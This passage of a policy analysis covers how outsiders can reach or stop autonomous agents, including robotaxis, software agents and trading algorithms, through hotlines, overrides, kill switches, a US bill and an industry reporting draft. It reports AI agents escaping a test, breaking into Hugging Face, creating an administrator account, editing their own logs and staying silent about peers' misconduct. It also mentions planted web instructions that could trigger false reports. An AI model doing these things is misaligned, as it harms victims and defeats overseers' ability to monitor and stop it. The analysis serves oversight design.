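The EU's e-Evidence Regulation, which covers electronic evidence in criminal cases, comes closest to grading requests by what they would reveal. It has applied since 18 August 2026 in every member state except Denmark. CADE's *EU e-Evidence Regulation introduces new cross-border access rules* explains that authorities in one country can send orders directly to a company's designated office or legal representative in another. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026), a company that receives a preservation order must comply immediately, but it generally has ten days to hand data over, or eight hours in an urgent case. Preservation lasts 60 days,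 and authorities can extend it by 30, according to McCann FitzGerald's *E-Evidence Regulation*.

Preserving data doesn't disclose it, so a company can do so immediately and examine the order afterwards. The regulation weakens this protection with an exception for some emergencies, when authorities can demand a user's identity before a judge or prosecutor has approved the order. They must then seek approval within 48 hours. If they don't get it, they must delete the data or restrict its use, although they will already have seen the user's name.

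### Agents that report other agents

According to Euronews' *Got a rogue AI?* (2026), two hotlines opened in September 2026 for AI agents to report suspected misbehaviour by other agents. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, also has a hotline and asks humans not to use it. Greenblatt publishes cryptographic keys so that an agent can confirm whose hotline it has reached, but cannot use them to identify who is writing.

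Agents sometimes see misbehaviour long before any human does. In the Hugging Face break-in, hundreds of agents could read each other's messages for days. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that none of the roughly 1,200 agents alerted OpenAI, although some asked each other what was allowed. Investigators found that three to six had briefly considered telling a human, according to the newsletter Platformer. A hotline might have prompted one of those few to report, but it is of little use when agents go along with their peers.

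An agent that wants to report may have trouble getting through. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, Schneier published two unsolicited emails from senders who described themselves as autonomous agents. One wrote that CAPTCHAs had blocked it on several websites, even though it openly said it was an agent. A complaints form with a CAPTCHA would block it too. When a reader suggested that a person might be posing as an agent, Schneier answered "Possibly" and added that both emails read like AI writing.

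It may not matter who wrote a report if somebody can check the contents. The second sender had surveyed sign-up forms on social media sites, found that 8 of 257 contained traps for AI systems, and published its tool so that others could repeat the count. A report about another agent should likewise include times, account names and actions that that agent's operator can look up. Platformer also reported that the agents in the OpenAI test repeatedly tried to edit the logs of what they had done, so the operator needs records that the agents cannot change. A dishonest agent could forge evidence against an honest one, and an attacker could plant instructions on a web page that make a well-behaved agent send a false report.

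Even honest agents would raise many false alarms. Suppose 10 of an operator's 1,000 agents are misbehaving. If the others report nine of those ten but wrongly report 2 per cent of the 990 well-behaved agents, the operator receives 9 correct reports and about 20 false ones, so each report has a 31 per cent chance of being right. By the hotel's arithmetic, that is enough to justify briefly pausing the accused agent, but far from enough to justify halting the whole fleet. Ten matching reports from copies of one model are also weaker evidence than ten from unrelated witnesses, because the copies may all make the same mistake.

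If the reported agent belongs to someone else, hotline staff have no power to stop it. Like any other third party, they have to trace its operator, reach someone there, and persuade them to act on a machine's report. A hotline that checked reports before passing them on could build a record of accuracy, much as a trusted flagger does, and operators could then give its calls priority.

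## Stopping an agent when no human answers in time

When none of the operator's staff answer, an outsider may be able to rely on the agent's own safe routine. Failing that, someone at the scene may be able to take control of the agent, or another company may be able to cut off something it needs.

### What the agent does by default

By default, a driverless car stops in a minimal risk condition. The California DMV defines this only in terms of the risk of a crash, so a car can meet the definition while blocking a fire station's exit. Germany's Road Traffic Act defines the term more broadly, as the condition that gives the greatest possible safety to passengers, other road users and third parties, with due regard to the traffic. Under that wording, a regulator could argue that a car blocking a fire engine has not reached a minimal risk condition.

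Some stops also endanger the people in the car. Motor1 reports that in March 2026 a Waymo in Austin stopped between the railway tracks and the crossing arm. Two months earlier, another drove onto light rail tracks in Phoenix, and its passenger fled on foot before a train arrived. If a train is coming, the best number to call may be the one on the crossing sign, because the railway can stop the train.

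Moving out of the way can be worse than stopping. The Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco had first stopped, then dragged the pedestrian because its software was trying to pull over to the side of the road. No single default suits both that street and the fire station, so the software needs to know what is around the car, and sometimes whether someone is under it, before choosing whether to stay or move.

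Drones have a similar routine for a lost control link. A typical consumer drone climbs to a height the pilot set before take-off, flies back to the take-off point and lands. Pilots can often set it to hover or land on the spot instead. EU Regulation 2019/945 requires drones in classes C1 to C3, which weigh up to 25 kilograms, to have a reliable and predictable way to recover the link or end the flight in a way that reduces the danger to others. Each option can go wrong. A drone returning at 30 metres may hit a 40-metre crane, and one that lands on the spot may come down on a motorway. Returning has the advantage of leading police to the take-off point.

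These routines start when the machine loses its connection to its operator, so an outsider's unanswered call to the operator does not trigger them. A drone whose controller has fallen asleep at a working console keeps flying because the link is intact. A car's software could treat an unanswered call from its voice device as a fault and, after 30 seconds, unlock the doors and release the controls. That might be acceptable for an empty car, but it would endanger a passenger if someone outside wanted to rob them.

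Many software agents have no rule for what to do when no human answers, so they continue until they finish the task, run out of money or crash. An operator can make an agent stop by default by giving it permission to run that expires unless renewed. If MJ Rathbun's permission had lasted 12 hours, its run would have ended four hours after it attacked Scott Shambaugh, unless the operator had renewed the permission. The operator might well have renewed it, but would have had to decide to keep the agent running. However, useful agents would also stop whenever somebody forgot to renew their permission.

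### Taking the wheel

A local override lets someone at the scene stop or move an agent without its operator. For a driverless car with ordinary controls, this normally means an officer gets in and drives.

In May 2026 a gas explosion at an apartment building in the Oak Cliff area of Dallas killed three people. KERA News' *Oak Cliff apartment explosion first responder was blocked by a Waymo* (2026) describes body camera footage of a deputy constable, Jonathan Banda, approaching an empty Waymo sideways in the street. He repeatedly told it to "go forward" and reached inside to grab the steering wheel. The car then connected to an assistant, who said "One second". More than 30 seconds later, the assistant said the system seemed to have a problem. Banda said he would move the car himself, and the assistant asked for his agency and badge number first. Banda got in and drove the car out of the street.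 The encounter took about three and a half minutes.

Waymo told KERA News that the car had been making a three-point turn to leave the area and was waiting for traffic that kept passing. If that is right, the car might have left sooner had Banda ignored it, but he had no way to know that. An outside display showing that the car was about to complete its turn might have helped more than a faster assistant.

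The officer who moved a Waymo at the scene of the Austin shooting in March had less trouble. The local ambulance service said he followed established protocol and that the car only briefly interfered with one ambulance's access, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026). By contrast, SFist's *Two Stalled Waymos Gummed Up Lurie's Chinatown Inauguration Party* (2025) quotes a San Francisco Fire Department report from about 18 months earlier, in which getting a car into manual mode took more than eight minutes. Delays may have shortened since then, but a few publicised cases are not enough to show a trend.

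In all three cases, the person at the scene was talking to Waymo's remote staff before driving the car. The override therefore relied at least partly on the contact it is supposed to replace. To work when nobody answers, the override needs a way to release the controls at the scene, such as a key or code that emergency services already hold.

It also needs an officer who knows how to reach the remote staff, check for passengers, confirm that the software has disengaged, and then drive an unfamiliar car. Banda tried giving the car spoken orders, which suggests what people do without a practised routine. Waymo says it has trained emergency responders from more than 150 agencies, and it publishes separate guides for its two current vehicles, the Jaguar I-PACE and the Ojai. The Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA) has worked with the company on a free online course, also open to ambulance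 crews and tow-truck operators.

Officers have more to learn as the number of companies grows. Police officials from four cities told the Police Executive Research Forum (PERF) that vehicles and operating procedures differed between companies. A common release procedure would be easier to remember than a separate manual for each fleet, but it still wouldn't let an officer drive a Zoox robotaxi, which has no steering wheel or pedals. For a vehicle like that, the local override would have to be a control that moves it slowly to the kerb.

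Every override also takes an emergency worker away from other work. TechCrunch's *Waymo relies on firefighters and police to bail out stuck robotaxis* identified at least six cases in which first responders took control of the company's cars during emergencies. In one, near a fire in Redwood City, California, a Waymo employee wanted officers to drive the car away and find its passenger another ride. During San Francisco's blackout, people had to retrieve Waymos manually at least 63 times, according to SFCTA. City officials and Waymo agreed at the March hearing that the company relied too heavily on first responders for this. An override helps when seconds matter, but an operator that can count on the police to use it has less reason to pay for roadside crews.

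### Cutting an agent off from what it needs

A software agent usually depends on several companies besides its operator. Its model may run on a provider's computers, its program may run on a rented machine, and its messages may go out through accounts on other platforms. Each company can cut off the service it provides without the operator's agreement.

| Company | What it can halt | What may continue |
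|---|---|---|
| Platform that suspends an account | The agent's actions through that account | The agent itself, and its work on other sites |
| Host that stops a machine | Every program on that machine | Copies and scheduled jobs on other machines |
| Model provider that revokes a key | The agent's use of that provider's models | Programs the agent has already started, and agents using other models |

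The key in the last row is a code that the operator's software sends with each request to the model. Without a valid key, the agent gets no more answers from the provider and can't plan its next step. The provider therefore has the most power of the three to stop an agent that uses one company's model to work on many platforms. MJ Rathbun's operator switched between several companies' models, so each company could have halted only part of the agent's work. If a person runs a downloaded model at home, there is no provider that can cut off the agent's access.

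Hosts can stop an agent more precisely if it has a machine to itself, because shutting down a machine it shares with a company's website or payment system takes those down too. Hosts can also freeze the machine and save a copy of its disk, which keeps evidence that might identify the operator.

A provider may be unable to separate the users it wants to stop from everyone else. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users. The department lifted the controls later that month. The restriction concerned the models' abilities, not a malfunctioning agent, but a provider that received a complaint without an account name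 or identifier would face a similar choice between cutting off thousands of customers who had done nothing wrong and leaving the agent running while it searched.

These companies also have less information than the operator. A model provider sees the text that passes through its model, but may not know whether the agent is attacking a network or testing it with permission. A platform sees only what happens on its own site. Intermediaries are therefore best suited to suspending the agent briefly while somebody tries to reach the operator.

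### What a half-finished task leaves behind

Stopping an agent does not undo what it has done. Suppose an agent is moving a customer's booking from one hotel to another. It cancels the first room, but the provider revokes its access before it can book the second, so the customer arrives in the city with nowhere to sleep. If the agent had booked the new room first, the same interruption would have left the customer with two rooms, which costs money but is easy to correct.

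Databases solve part of this problem with transactions, groups of changes that either all take effect or all fail. If the power goes out halfway through a transfer between two accounts in one bank's database, the database restores both balances. Transactions like this do not work across two hotels with separate booking systems. In 1987 Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described an alternative for long tasks, which they called a saga. Each step in a saga has another step that compensates for it, such as cancelling a booking. If the task fails, the system runs the compensating steps for everything already done.

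An agent that has just lost its model can't be relied on to run those steps, so a separate program or a person has to run them from a list kept outside the agent. Some actions, like sending an email or publishing a customer's address, can't be undone. An operator could put these last in the task or require a human to approve them.

An agent may also leave behind copied passwords, new accounts and scheduled jobs that keep working after it is stopped. The agents that attacked Hugging Face created an administrator account inside OpenAI's systems on 19 July, and stopping them would not by itself have closed it. A complete stop therefore includes finding and cancelling whatever access the agent obtained. Cancelling access can be a victim's quickest defence, because the victim can replace its stolen passwords without knowing who operates the agent.

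### Kill functionality in automated trading

Financial firms have used fast automated trading programs for decades, and European regulators have written rules for stopping them. Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires an investment firm that trades by algorithm to have "kill functionality", the ability to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every trading venue it connects to. The firm must also know which algorithm and which trader, trading desk or client is responsible for each order, so it can cancel one program's orders and leave the others.

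Compliance staff must either have access to the kill functionality or be in direct contact at all times with someone who does. The trader in charge of an algorithm and a separate risk control team must both monitor it in real time. Their systems must generate alerts within five seconds of the relevant event. The firm must then act as soon as possible, withdrawing from the market in an orderly way if necessary.

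The regulation also requires that the financial regulator and the trading venues be able to reach the firm's monitoring staff at all times, and that the firm periodically test its communication channels, including its procedures for contact outside trading hours. A companion regulation, 2017/584, gives venues their own kill function. A venue can use it when a member asks for help because it cannot delete its own orders, or after the venue or the regulator has suspended that member. Together, these rules come closer to a complete system of contact and override than the rules for driverless cars or drones, but they do not specify how many seconds a human has to answer the regulator's call.

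American rules are less specific. The Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) Rule 15c3-5, adopted in 2010, requires brokers with market access to keep direct and exclusive control of their risk controls, and to block orders that exceed set credit or capital limits or appear to be mistakes. Surveillance staff must receive reports of completed trades immediately. The rule does not mention a kill switch or set a deadline in seconds for alerts. In 2015 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures, proposed requiring kill switches, but it withdrew the proposal in 2020.

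On 1 August 2012, a faulty software update caused Knight Capital, a large American trading firm, to send millions of orders while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight had no effective way to stop them, took about 45 minutes to do so, and lost more than $460 million. According to the SEC's order, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 automated emails about the error before the market opened, but the firm had not designed these messages as alerts and staff did not act on them. While looking for the fault, employees removed the new software from seven servers where it was working properly, which made the problem worse. It might have been better to stop all trading before looking for the cause.

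Cancelling orders would not have reversed the trades Knight had already made. When the orders stopped, it held about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of others it did not own. It had to trade its way out of both positions.

Trading suits a kill switch unusually well because firms need authorisation, their orders pass through a limited number of venues, and each order can be traced to an algorithm. An agent that sends emails, rents machines and opens accounts has no comparable checkpoint for all its actions.

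### New points of attack

Criminals could take over or imitate any channel that can stop an agent. For a trading firm, a false stop costs little compared with being unable to stop. Knight's revenue in 2011 was about $1.4 billion, or roughly $14,000 for each minute the market was open, so a hoax that halted the firm for five minutes would have cost it about $70,000 in revenue. If Knight had stopped after five minutes on 1 August instead of 45, and its losses had built up evenly, it would have saved about $410 million. More than 5,000 such hoaxes would have been needed to cancel out that saving. A halt in a volatile market could cost much more than the average, but the cost would have to be far higher still to change the conclusion.

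The objection is much stronger for a fleet of cars. A forged order to stop 3,000 robotaxis at once could repeat what happened during San Francisco's blackout in every city the company serves, with ambulances stuck behind the cars. An attacker who could steer the cars would be even more dangerous. But a fleet without any override can also cause harmful delays, like the 40 minutes a crew waited in San Francisco.

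As with checks on callers, the protection a channel needs depends on what it can do and how many agents it reaches. Only a thief standing next to a car can misuse its physical release. Powers over a whole fleet or model should have the strictest protection, such as requiring two people to approve an order. Most emergencies that outsiders report involve one agent, so operators can offer the narrow powers widely and reserve the broad ones for a few people.

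### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would give the federal government one of those broad powers. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would exercise the power through its cybersecurity agency, CISA.

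The bill covers AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It applies to companies that run such a system or build one into their own product, offer the technology to others, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. DHS would have to update these definitions within 90 days of enactment and then every year. Companies that offer the technology only for personal, academic or non-commercial use would be exempt.

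Covered companies would have to be able to stop their models from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The power to suspend one account matters most for an ordinary victim, since it would stop one customer's agent without the disruption Anthropic's users experienced in June. DHS would also have to consider requiring milder steps, such as slowing a model down or moving work that depends on it to a backup system. With a backup, a shutdown would leave fewer tasks half-finished.

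DHS could order a company to act after determining that one of these incidents had occurred outside structured testing:

- The AI system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- Its unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

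The damage threshold is high, but the loss-of-control trigger has no threshold. Read literally, it could cover a shopping agent that pursues a harmless goal nobody gave it, and the company would have to report this to DHS within 15 days of learning of it. DHS would probably need to narrow the definition to avoid thousands of trivial reports.

The exclusion for testing creates the opposite problem. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face break-in began inside a test and used a model that OpenAI had not released. The bill's definition of red-teaming, or adversarial testing, requires a controlled environment, so DHS could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents escaped. OpenAI could reply that the agents were still part of "other structured testing", which the bill does not define. The text on Lieu's website is dated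 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure, which may explain why it deals so poorly with the case its sponsors cited. Congress could fix this by ending the exclusion whenever an agent affects someone outside the test.

An order could include any of the required shutdown measures but would have to be proportionate to the incident. The company would have to preserve the model and its records, notify affected operators and users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied, all "as soon as practicable". DHS would then verify compliance by audit or inspection. The company would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, but the order would remain in force meanwhile. If DHS did not decide within five days, the request would fail. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days of its issue.

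Breaking the emergency provisions could cost a company up to $20 million a day, and breaking the Act's other rules up to $2 million a day, in each case after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. One day's penalty at the higher maximum would equal 4 per cent of annual revenue from the technology for a company earning $500 million a year from it, and 0.1 per cent for one earning $20 billion.

The bill would not require companies to give DHS the telephone number of a person with access to the shutdown controls, or require DHS to name an officer whom companies or victims could call. It gives victims no right to request an order and sets no deadline for DHS to decide whether to issue one. Had the bill been in force in July, Hugging Face would have had to persuade DHS to act without knowing whose model was attacking it. The European trading rules show that lawmakers could add a contact duty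 in a few sentences, including a requirement to test it.

Some foreign governments worry about who would control a shutdown. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes growing wariness abroad of Washington's apparent control over American models. It cites a Reuters report that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked US diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch" on American technology. The bill requires proportionate action, a report to Congress and court review, which offer some protection against misuse, but it would give no right of appeal to a hospital in another country that lost access to a model.

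In late November 2026 the bill, H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act* lists 12 cosponsors as of 19 October, two of them Republicans. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected caucus chair on 18 November, wants the House and Senate to pass the bill before the present Congress ends in early January. Otherwise it will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. A separate Senate bill by the Republican John Kennedy failed in September when another Republican, Rand Paul, blocked it, as Touchberry reported in *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul* (2026). Democrats will control both houses from January, but Giella reports in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (2026) that President Trump said before the midterm elections he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority.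 Giella also describes AI as one of the few policy areas with support from both parties.

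## Who must provide the contact, and how the duty is enforced

Several companies can often stop the same agent, so a law that requires a reachable contact has to specify who must provide it. Otherwise each company can send the caller to another. The duty could fall on the developer of the model, the company that sells the finished agent, the host or platform it uses, or the operator who starts it. Ideally, it would fall on someone who is easy for a stranger to find, can recognise the agent and stop it, and can afford to staff a telephone line, but for some agents nobody meets all these criteria.

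### Three agents compared

It is easy to decide who must provide the contact for a robotaxi fleet. Waymo develops the driving software and runs the cars, and police can identify the company from the car itself. The passenger only chooses the destination. California places its duties on the manufacturer. For traffic violations, the Los Angeles Times article *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles* quotes the reasoning that "the manufacturer is the entity responsible for correcting the behavior". The same reasoning suits a telephone line, because the manufacturer can move the car right away and fix the software later. If another firm runs the fleet, the manufacturer can pay that firm to answer calls, but an officer still has only one company to hold responsible.

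A purchasing agent involves more companies. Suppose a furniture maker with 50 employees buys an agent from a software company, which rents the model from an AI developer. One night the agent repeats an order for oak boards every few minutes, and a sawmill's night shift starts cutting the wood to size. The sawmill sees the furniture maker's name on the orders, but the furniture maker's office is closed. The software company has staff on duty who could find and pause the agent, but the sawmill has never heard of that company. The AI developer might see only requests from the software company, so cutting off access could stop the agents of all the software company's customers.

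The furniture maker should therefore hold the duty, and the software company should provide the phone line as part of the product, with the number printed on every order. Only the furniture maker knows whether it wanted that much oak, so the software company's staff would briefly pause the agent and wake someone at the furniture maker.

Senator Warner's draft bill on agents also covers both kinds of company. According to DLA Piper's *Senator Warner's discussion draft on securing AI agents* (2026), its duties fall on providers, meaning those who operate or offer an agent. A law on contacts that used this definition would also need to specify who answers first. Otherwise, the furniture maker and the software company could each leave the job to the other.

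The third agent belongs to a hobbyist, who runs free software on a rented server and switches between several firms' models, as MJ Rathbun's operator did. Nobody sold the agent. The hobbyist can recognise and stop it at once, but strangers can't find the hobbyist, who is also unavailable while asleep. The model developers and platforms can each halt only part of its work. The hosting company can switch off the server, but it may not know that the server runs an agent, and the victim may not know which company hosts the agent.

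In this case the hobbyist should hold the duty, with the hosting company as a backstop. A platform that receives a complaint can see the network address the account connects from and pass the complaint to the hosting company. That company would forward it to the hobbyist and suspend the server if nobody replied within a set time. Because hosting companies could reasonably object to shutting down servers on a stranger's word, the rule should require evidence they can check, such as connection times that match their own records. If the agent runs on a home computer, there is no hosting company, and the victim depends on the platforms and model developers.

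| Agent | Easiest to find | Can recognise it | Can stop all of it | Can staff a line | Who should hold the duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi fleet | Manufacturer | Manufacturer | Manufacturer | Manufacturer | Manufacturer |
| Purchasing agent | Operator | Operator, seller | Operator, seller | Seller | Operator, using the seller's line |
| Hobbyist's agent | Platform | Operator | Operator, host | Host | Operator, with the host as backstop |

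The developer of a rented model is a poor choice to provide the contact in both software cases, because it knows too little about what the agent is supposed to do. But a developer that runs its own model, as OpenAI did in July, is also the operator, so it should provide the contact, including during internal tests.

### What a staffed line costs

Keeping one person on duty day and night takes 8,760 hours a year. Someone who works a 40-hour week and spends eight weeks a year on holiday, off sick or in training covers 1,760 of those hours, so the post needs five people. If each costs the employer $70,000 a year in pay, taxes and benefits, the post costs $350,000 a year.

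For a fleet of 3,000 robotaxis, that is $117 per car per year. Five posts, as in the earlier example of 30 calls an hour, would cost only about $1.60 per car per day. The furniture maker would need 10 per cent more staff to fill one post. A hobbyist who pays $20 a month for a server would spend more than 1,400 times as much on the post as on the server.

Shared answering services, which companies that ship hazardous materials already use, reduce this cost enormously. Suppose each small operator's agent prompts six calls a year, and each call takes ten minutes. By the Erlang formula, the figures are:

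| Operators sharing the line | Posts staffed day and night | Answered within 30 seconds | Yearly staff cost per operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Over 99.9% | $350,000 |
| 2,000 | 2 | 98% | $350 |
| 20,000 | 6 | 97% | $105 |

At the largest scale, each operator pays less than $9 a month. Software, premises and insurance might double that, which the furniture maker would hardly notice, but the hobbyist's combined bill for the server and line would nearly double. The hobbyist could do it more cheaply by running the agent only while awake and near a telephone. The agent would lose about a third of its working hours and the hobbyist would have to answer the calls, but would have no staff to pay.

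It makes more sense for legislators to exempt agents by what they can do than to exempt all small operators, because one person's agent can publish an attack or break into a server as easily as a large company's can. An agent that can spend money, publish, or log in to other people's systems needs a staffed line, but one that only summarises its owner's email hardly does.

A shared contact service could be overwhelmed when one fault affects many agents at once. If a bad software update affected 1 per cent of 20,000 agents, 200 victims might call within an hour, but six staff could handle only 36 ten-minute calls in that time. The service would need an arrangement with the software's seller so that one order could pause every affected agent.

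### What makes a shared service competent

Suppose the sawmill's night manager calls a shared service at 2 a.m. and reads out three order numbers. The employee who answers needs to be able to search the agent's log for those orders, pause the agent, and call someone at the furniture maker who can decide whether to restart it. If the employee can only take a message, the sawmill will keep cutting until the furniture maker opens at eight.

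When the furniture maker signs up, it must give the service a list of the accounts and identifiers its agent uses, a description of what the agent may buy, instructions for pausing it safely, and the home number of somebody with authority. It must also keep all this up to date. The service should refuse to cover any agent it can't pause without the operator's help, because operators pay for the service to cover the times when they can't answer.

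The service needs only limited control. Its software could let staff search the log for an order number without seeing the company's other purchases, and pause the agent without being able to give it new instructions. If staff could pause only one agent at a time, a thief with an employee's password could do less damage to the other 19,999 operators.

An operator that hires a service to act as its contact should remain responsible if the service fails to answer. Otherwise operators would have an incentive to choose the cheapest service without checking that it works.

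### Permits and the freeway ban

California can enforce its duty on robotaxi companies through the permits they need to operate. To get a permit for commercial service, a company must describe a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its vehicles and operations are safe. The California DMV may ask outside experts to review it. Once a company is operating, the DMV can limit its fleet size or restrict where, how fast or in what weather its cars drive. According to the law firm blog Inside Global Tech, the DMV can also revoke a permit if the cars pose an "unreasonable risk", which the regulations do not define, or an "imminent hazard".

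The DMV used these powers in November 2026. Paoletto reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026) that three Waymos had entered a closed construction zone on Highway 101 near Burlingame. A widely shared video also showed a Waymo on Highway 280 trying to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic. The DMV found that Waymo's cars kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrective action, and barred the company from the state's freeways starting 11 November. Waymo said that nobody had been hurt near the construction site and that there had been no collisions.

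The DMV barred Waymo from California freeways by modifying its permit, Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo then stopped using freeways in its other markets too, where the order didn't apply. The restriction will last until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

This case concerned driving, and no regulator has yet announced a similar penalty for slow answers. But it shows that the DMV can withdraw part of a service and leave the rest running, which is a more credible threat than closing a whole company. A suitable restriction for a failing hotline would cap the fleet at a size the staff can support. If a company with 3,000 cars answers too slowly whenever more than 2,000 are on the road, the DMV could limit it to 2,000 until it hires more people.

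Software agents have no equivalent permit. Warner's draft would let the Federal Trade Commission remove a provider from its register, as DLA Piper explains, but this would have little effect on an agent that never registered.

### Notices of noncompliance

Before July 2026, California police could not cite a driverless car because they had to issue citations to a licensed driver. Officers in San Bruno who saw a Waymo make an illegal U-turn, for example, could not issue a citation. Police can now issue a notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance to the manufacturer. The notice must include at least the alleged violation, the date, time and place, and the car's number plate, according to Public.Law's *Vehicle Code section 38752*.

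California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) explains how an officer delivers a notice of noncompliance to the company. The officer can tell the remote staff that a notice is coming and leave it in the car with the registration papers, hand it to a company employee at the scene, or, if there was no traffic stop, send it to the company's listed address. The company then has 72 hours to send the notice to the DMV, or 24 hours if the officer marked it as urgent because the car's driving seemed dangerous. A company that misses the deadline can lose its permit.

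The DMV investigates and decides what the company must fix. It can restrict or suspend the permit if violations continue, but the published procedure includes no fine. A notice doesn't create a presumption that the car is unsafe, and the company may contest it, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Vehicle Code*.

Notices are poorly suited to enforcing the 30-second rule. They cover violations by a vehicle while its software is driving, but a slow answer is a violation by the company. Only peace officers may issue them, and only after observing a violation. A police officer who saw a car parked illegally across a fire station's exit could issue a notice for the parking, but probably not for the ten minutes a dispatcher spent on hold with the company. The dispatcher would have to complain to the DMV about the delay.

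The DMV also receives the notices from the companies themselves. If a notice disappears from a glovebox, the DMV may not find out unless the police keep a copy and somebody compares the two sets of records.

### Test calls, published times and fines

A regulator could test a hotline by calling it without warning, naming a street corner, and asking which of the company's cars is nearest and what is behind that car. The test doesn't require anyone to move the car, but a receptionist without access to the cameras would fail. For a software agent, the regulator could set up a website, wait for the agent to visit, then call the operator with the time of the visit and ask what the agent did there.

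If a company answers 59 test calls in a row on time, that is good evidence that it meets a 95 per cent standard. But a company that answers 97 per cent of calls on time has only a 17 per cent chance of such a run, and one that answers 99 per cent on time has a 55 per cent chance. Fining every company with a late test call would therefore punish many that met the standard, so a regulator should treat a late call as a reason to test more.

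Companies could also publish their answer times for each city and month, including the longest wait. A company that published false figures would risk exposure, because dispatch centres have their own telephone records. San Francisco used such records to count the minutes its staff spent calling Waymo. The figures should include the time until the car moved, because a company could otherwise improve its results by answering quickly and then doing nothing.

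A fine works only if it costs the company more than hiring staff. At the earlier hotline with 30 calls an hour, a sixth person on duty would prevent about 7,900 late answers a year. If the post costs $350,000 a year, hiring saves the company money when the fine is above $44 per late call. An eighth person would prevent only about 535 late answers, so the fine would have to exceed $650. These figures assume that the regulator learns of every late call. If it learns of only one in 50, the fines must be 50 times larger, or about $2,200 and $33,000. Published answer times would let the regulator use much smaller fines to the same effect.

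### Liability for a late answer

Victims could also sue for harm that a timely answer would have prevented, but causation can be difficult to prove. Suppose a robotaxi blocks an ambulance on its way to a patient in cardiac arrest. The company answers three minutes late, and the delay cuts the patient's chance of survival from 60 to 30 per cent. Of every 100 such patients, 70 die, and 30 of those would have lived if the company had answered on time. The chance that the delay caused any particular death is therefore 30 ÷ 70, or 43 per cent. American civil courts normally require a claimant to show that the breach more likely than not caused the death, so the family would probably lose.

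Some US states allow claims for a lost chance of survival, though mostly in medical cases. Legislators could extend these claims to missed answer deadlines and award the family 43 per cent of the full damages. Over many cases, the company would pay for roughly the harm it caused.

California already requires robotaxi companies to prove that they can pay damages, through insurance, a surety bond or their own funds. But the DMV requirement concerns injuries and damage from collisions or accidents that the cars cause. If a stopped car blocks an ambulance without hitting anything, an insurer could argue that its policy does not cover the delay.

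Causation is often easier to prove for software, because logs record what the agent did after the victim called. If the sawmill calls at 2 a.m. and nobody answers until 6 a.m., it can list every order it received in between. Collecting damages from a hobbyist may be harder.

### The operator's duty to tell victims

Sometimes the operator discovers the problem first and has to find the victim. In August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, whose members include Nvidia, Cisco and Hugging Face, published a draft for a reporting system called the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, members would have to report when an AI system enters somebody else's system without permission, exposes confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects it has no permission. Members would also report some near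 misses.

The draft covers tests as well as released products. An operator would have to report what its agent did even if the agent had acted as though it were in a simulation. Members would have to preserve the agent's prompts, actions and credentials. A contact also needs these records when a victim calls.

| Who receives the information | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Affected organisations | As soon as possible |
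| Customers whose data may have been exposed | 72 hours |
| SAFE, in confidence | Four business days |
| The public, in a preliminary report where appropriate | 30 days |
| Update on the fixes | 90 days |

The 72-hour limit comes from the account in Cybersecurity Dive, and the others from Axios. Oddly, the limit in hours covers customers but not other victims. Hugging Face wasn't a customer of the agents that attacked it, so it would have had to rely on the "as soon as possible" standard. Scott Shambaugh might have had no right to a warning, because he was a volunteer and not an organisation.

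If the deadlines had run from 20 July, when OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible, the report to SAFE would have been due on 24 July and the preliminary public report on 19 August. OpenAI made its first public statement within a day, much sooner than SAFE would require. But on 28 July it was still notifying the owners of other services its agents had used. A fixed deadline for notifying victims would have helped, because people can't replace stolen passwords until they know about the theft.

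The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) compares the system to NASA's confidential reporting scheme for aviation and says its purpose is learning rather than blame or enforcement. That may encourage companies to be frank, but SAFE would be voluntary and offers no formal legal protection for what they disclose. Cybersecurity Dive notes that OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had both broken into other companies' systems during tests, are not members of the alliance.

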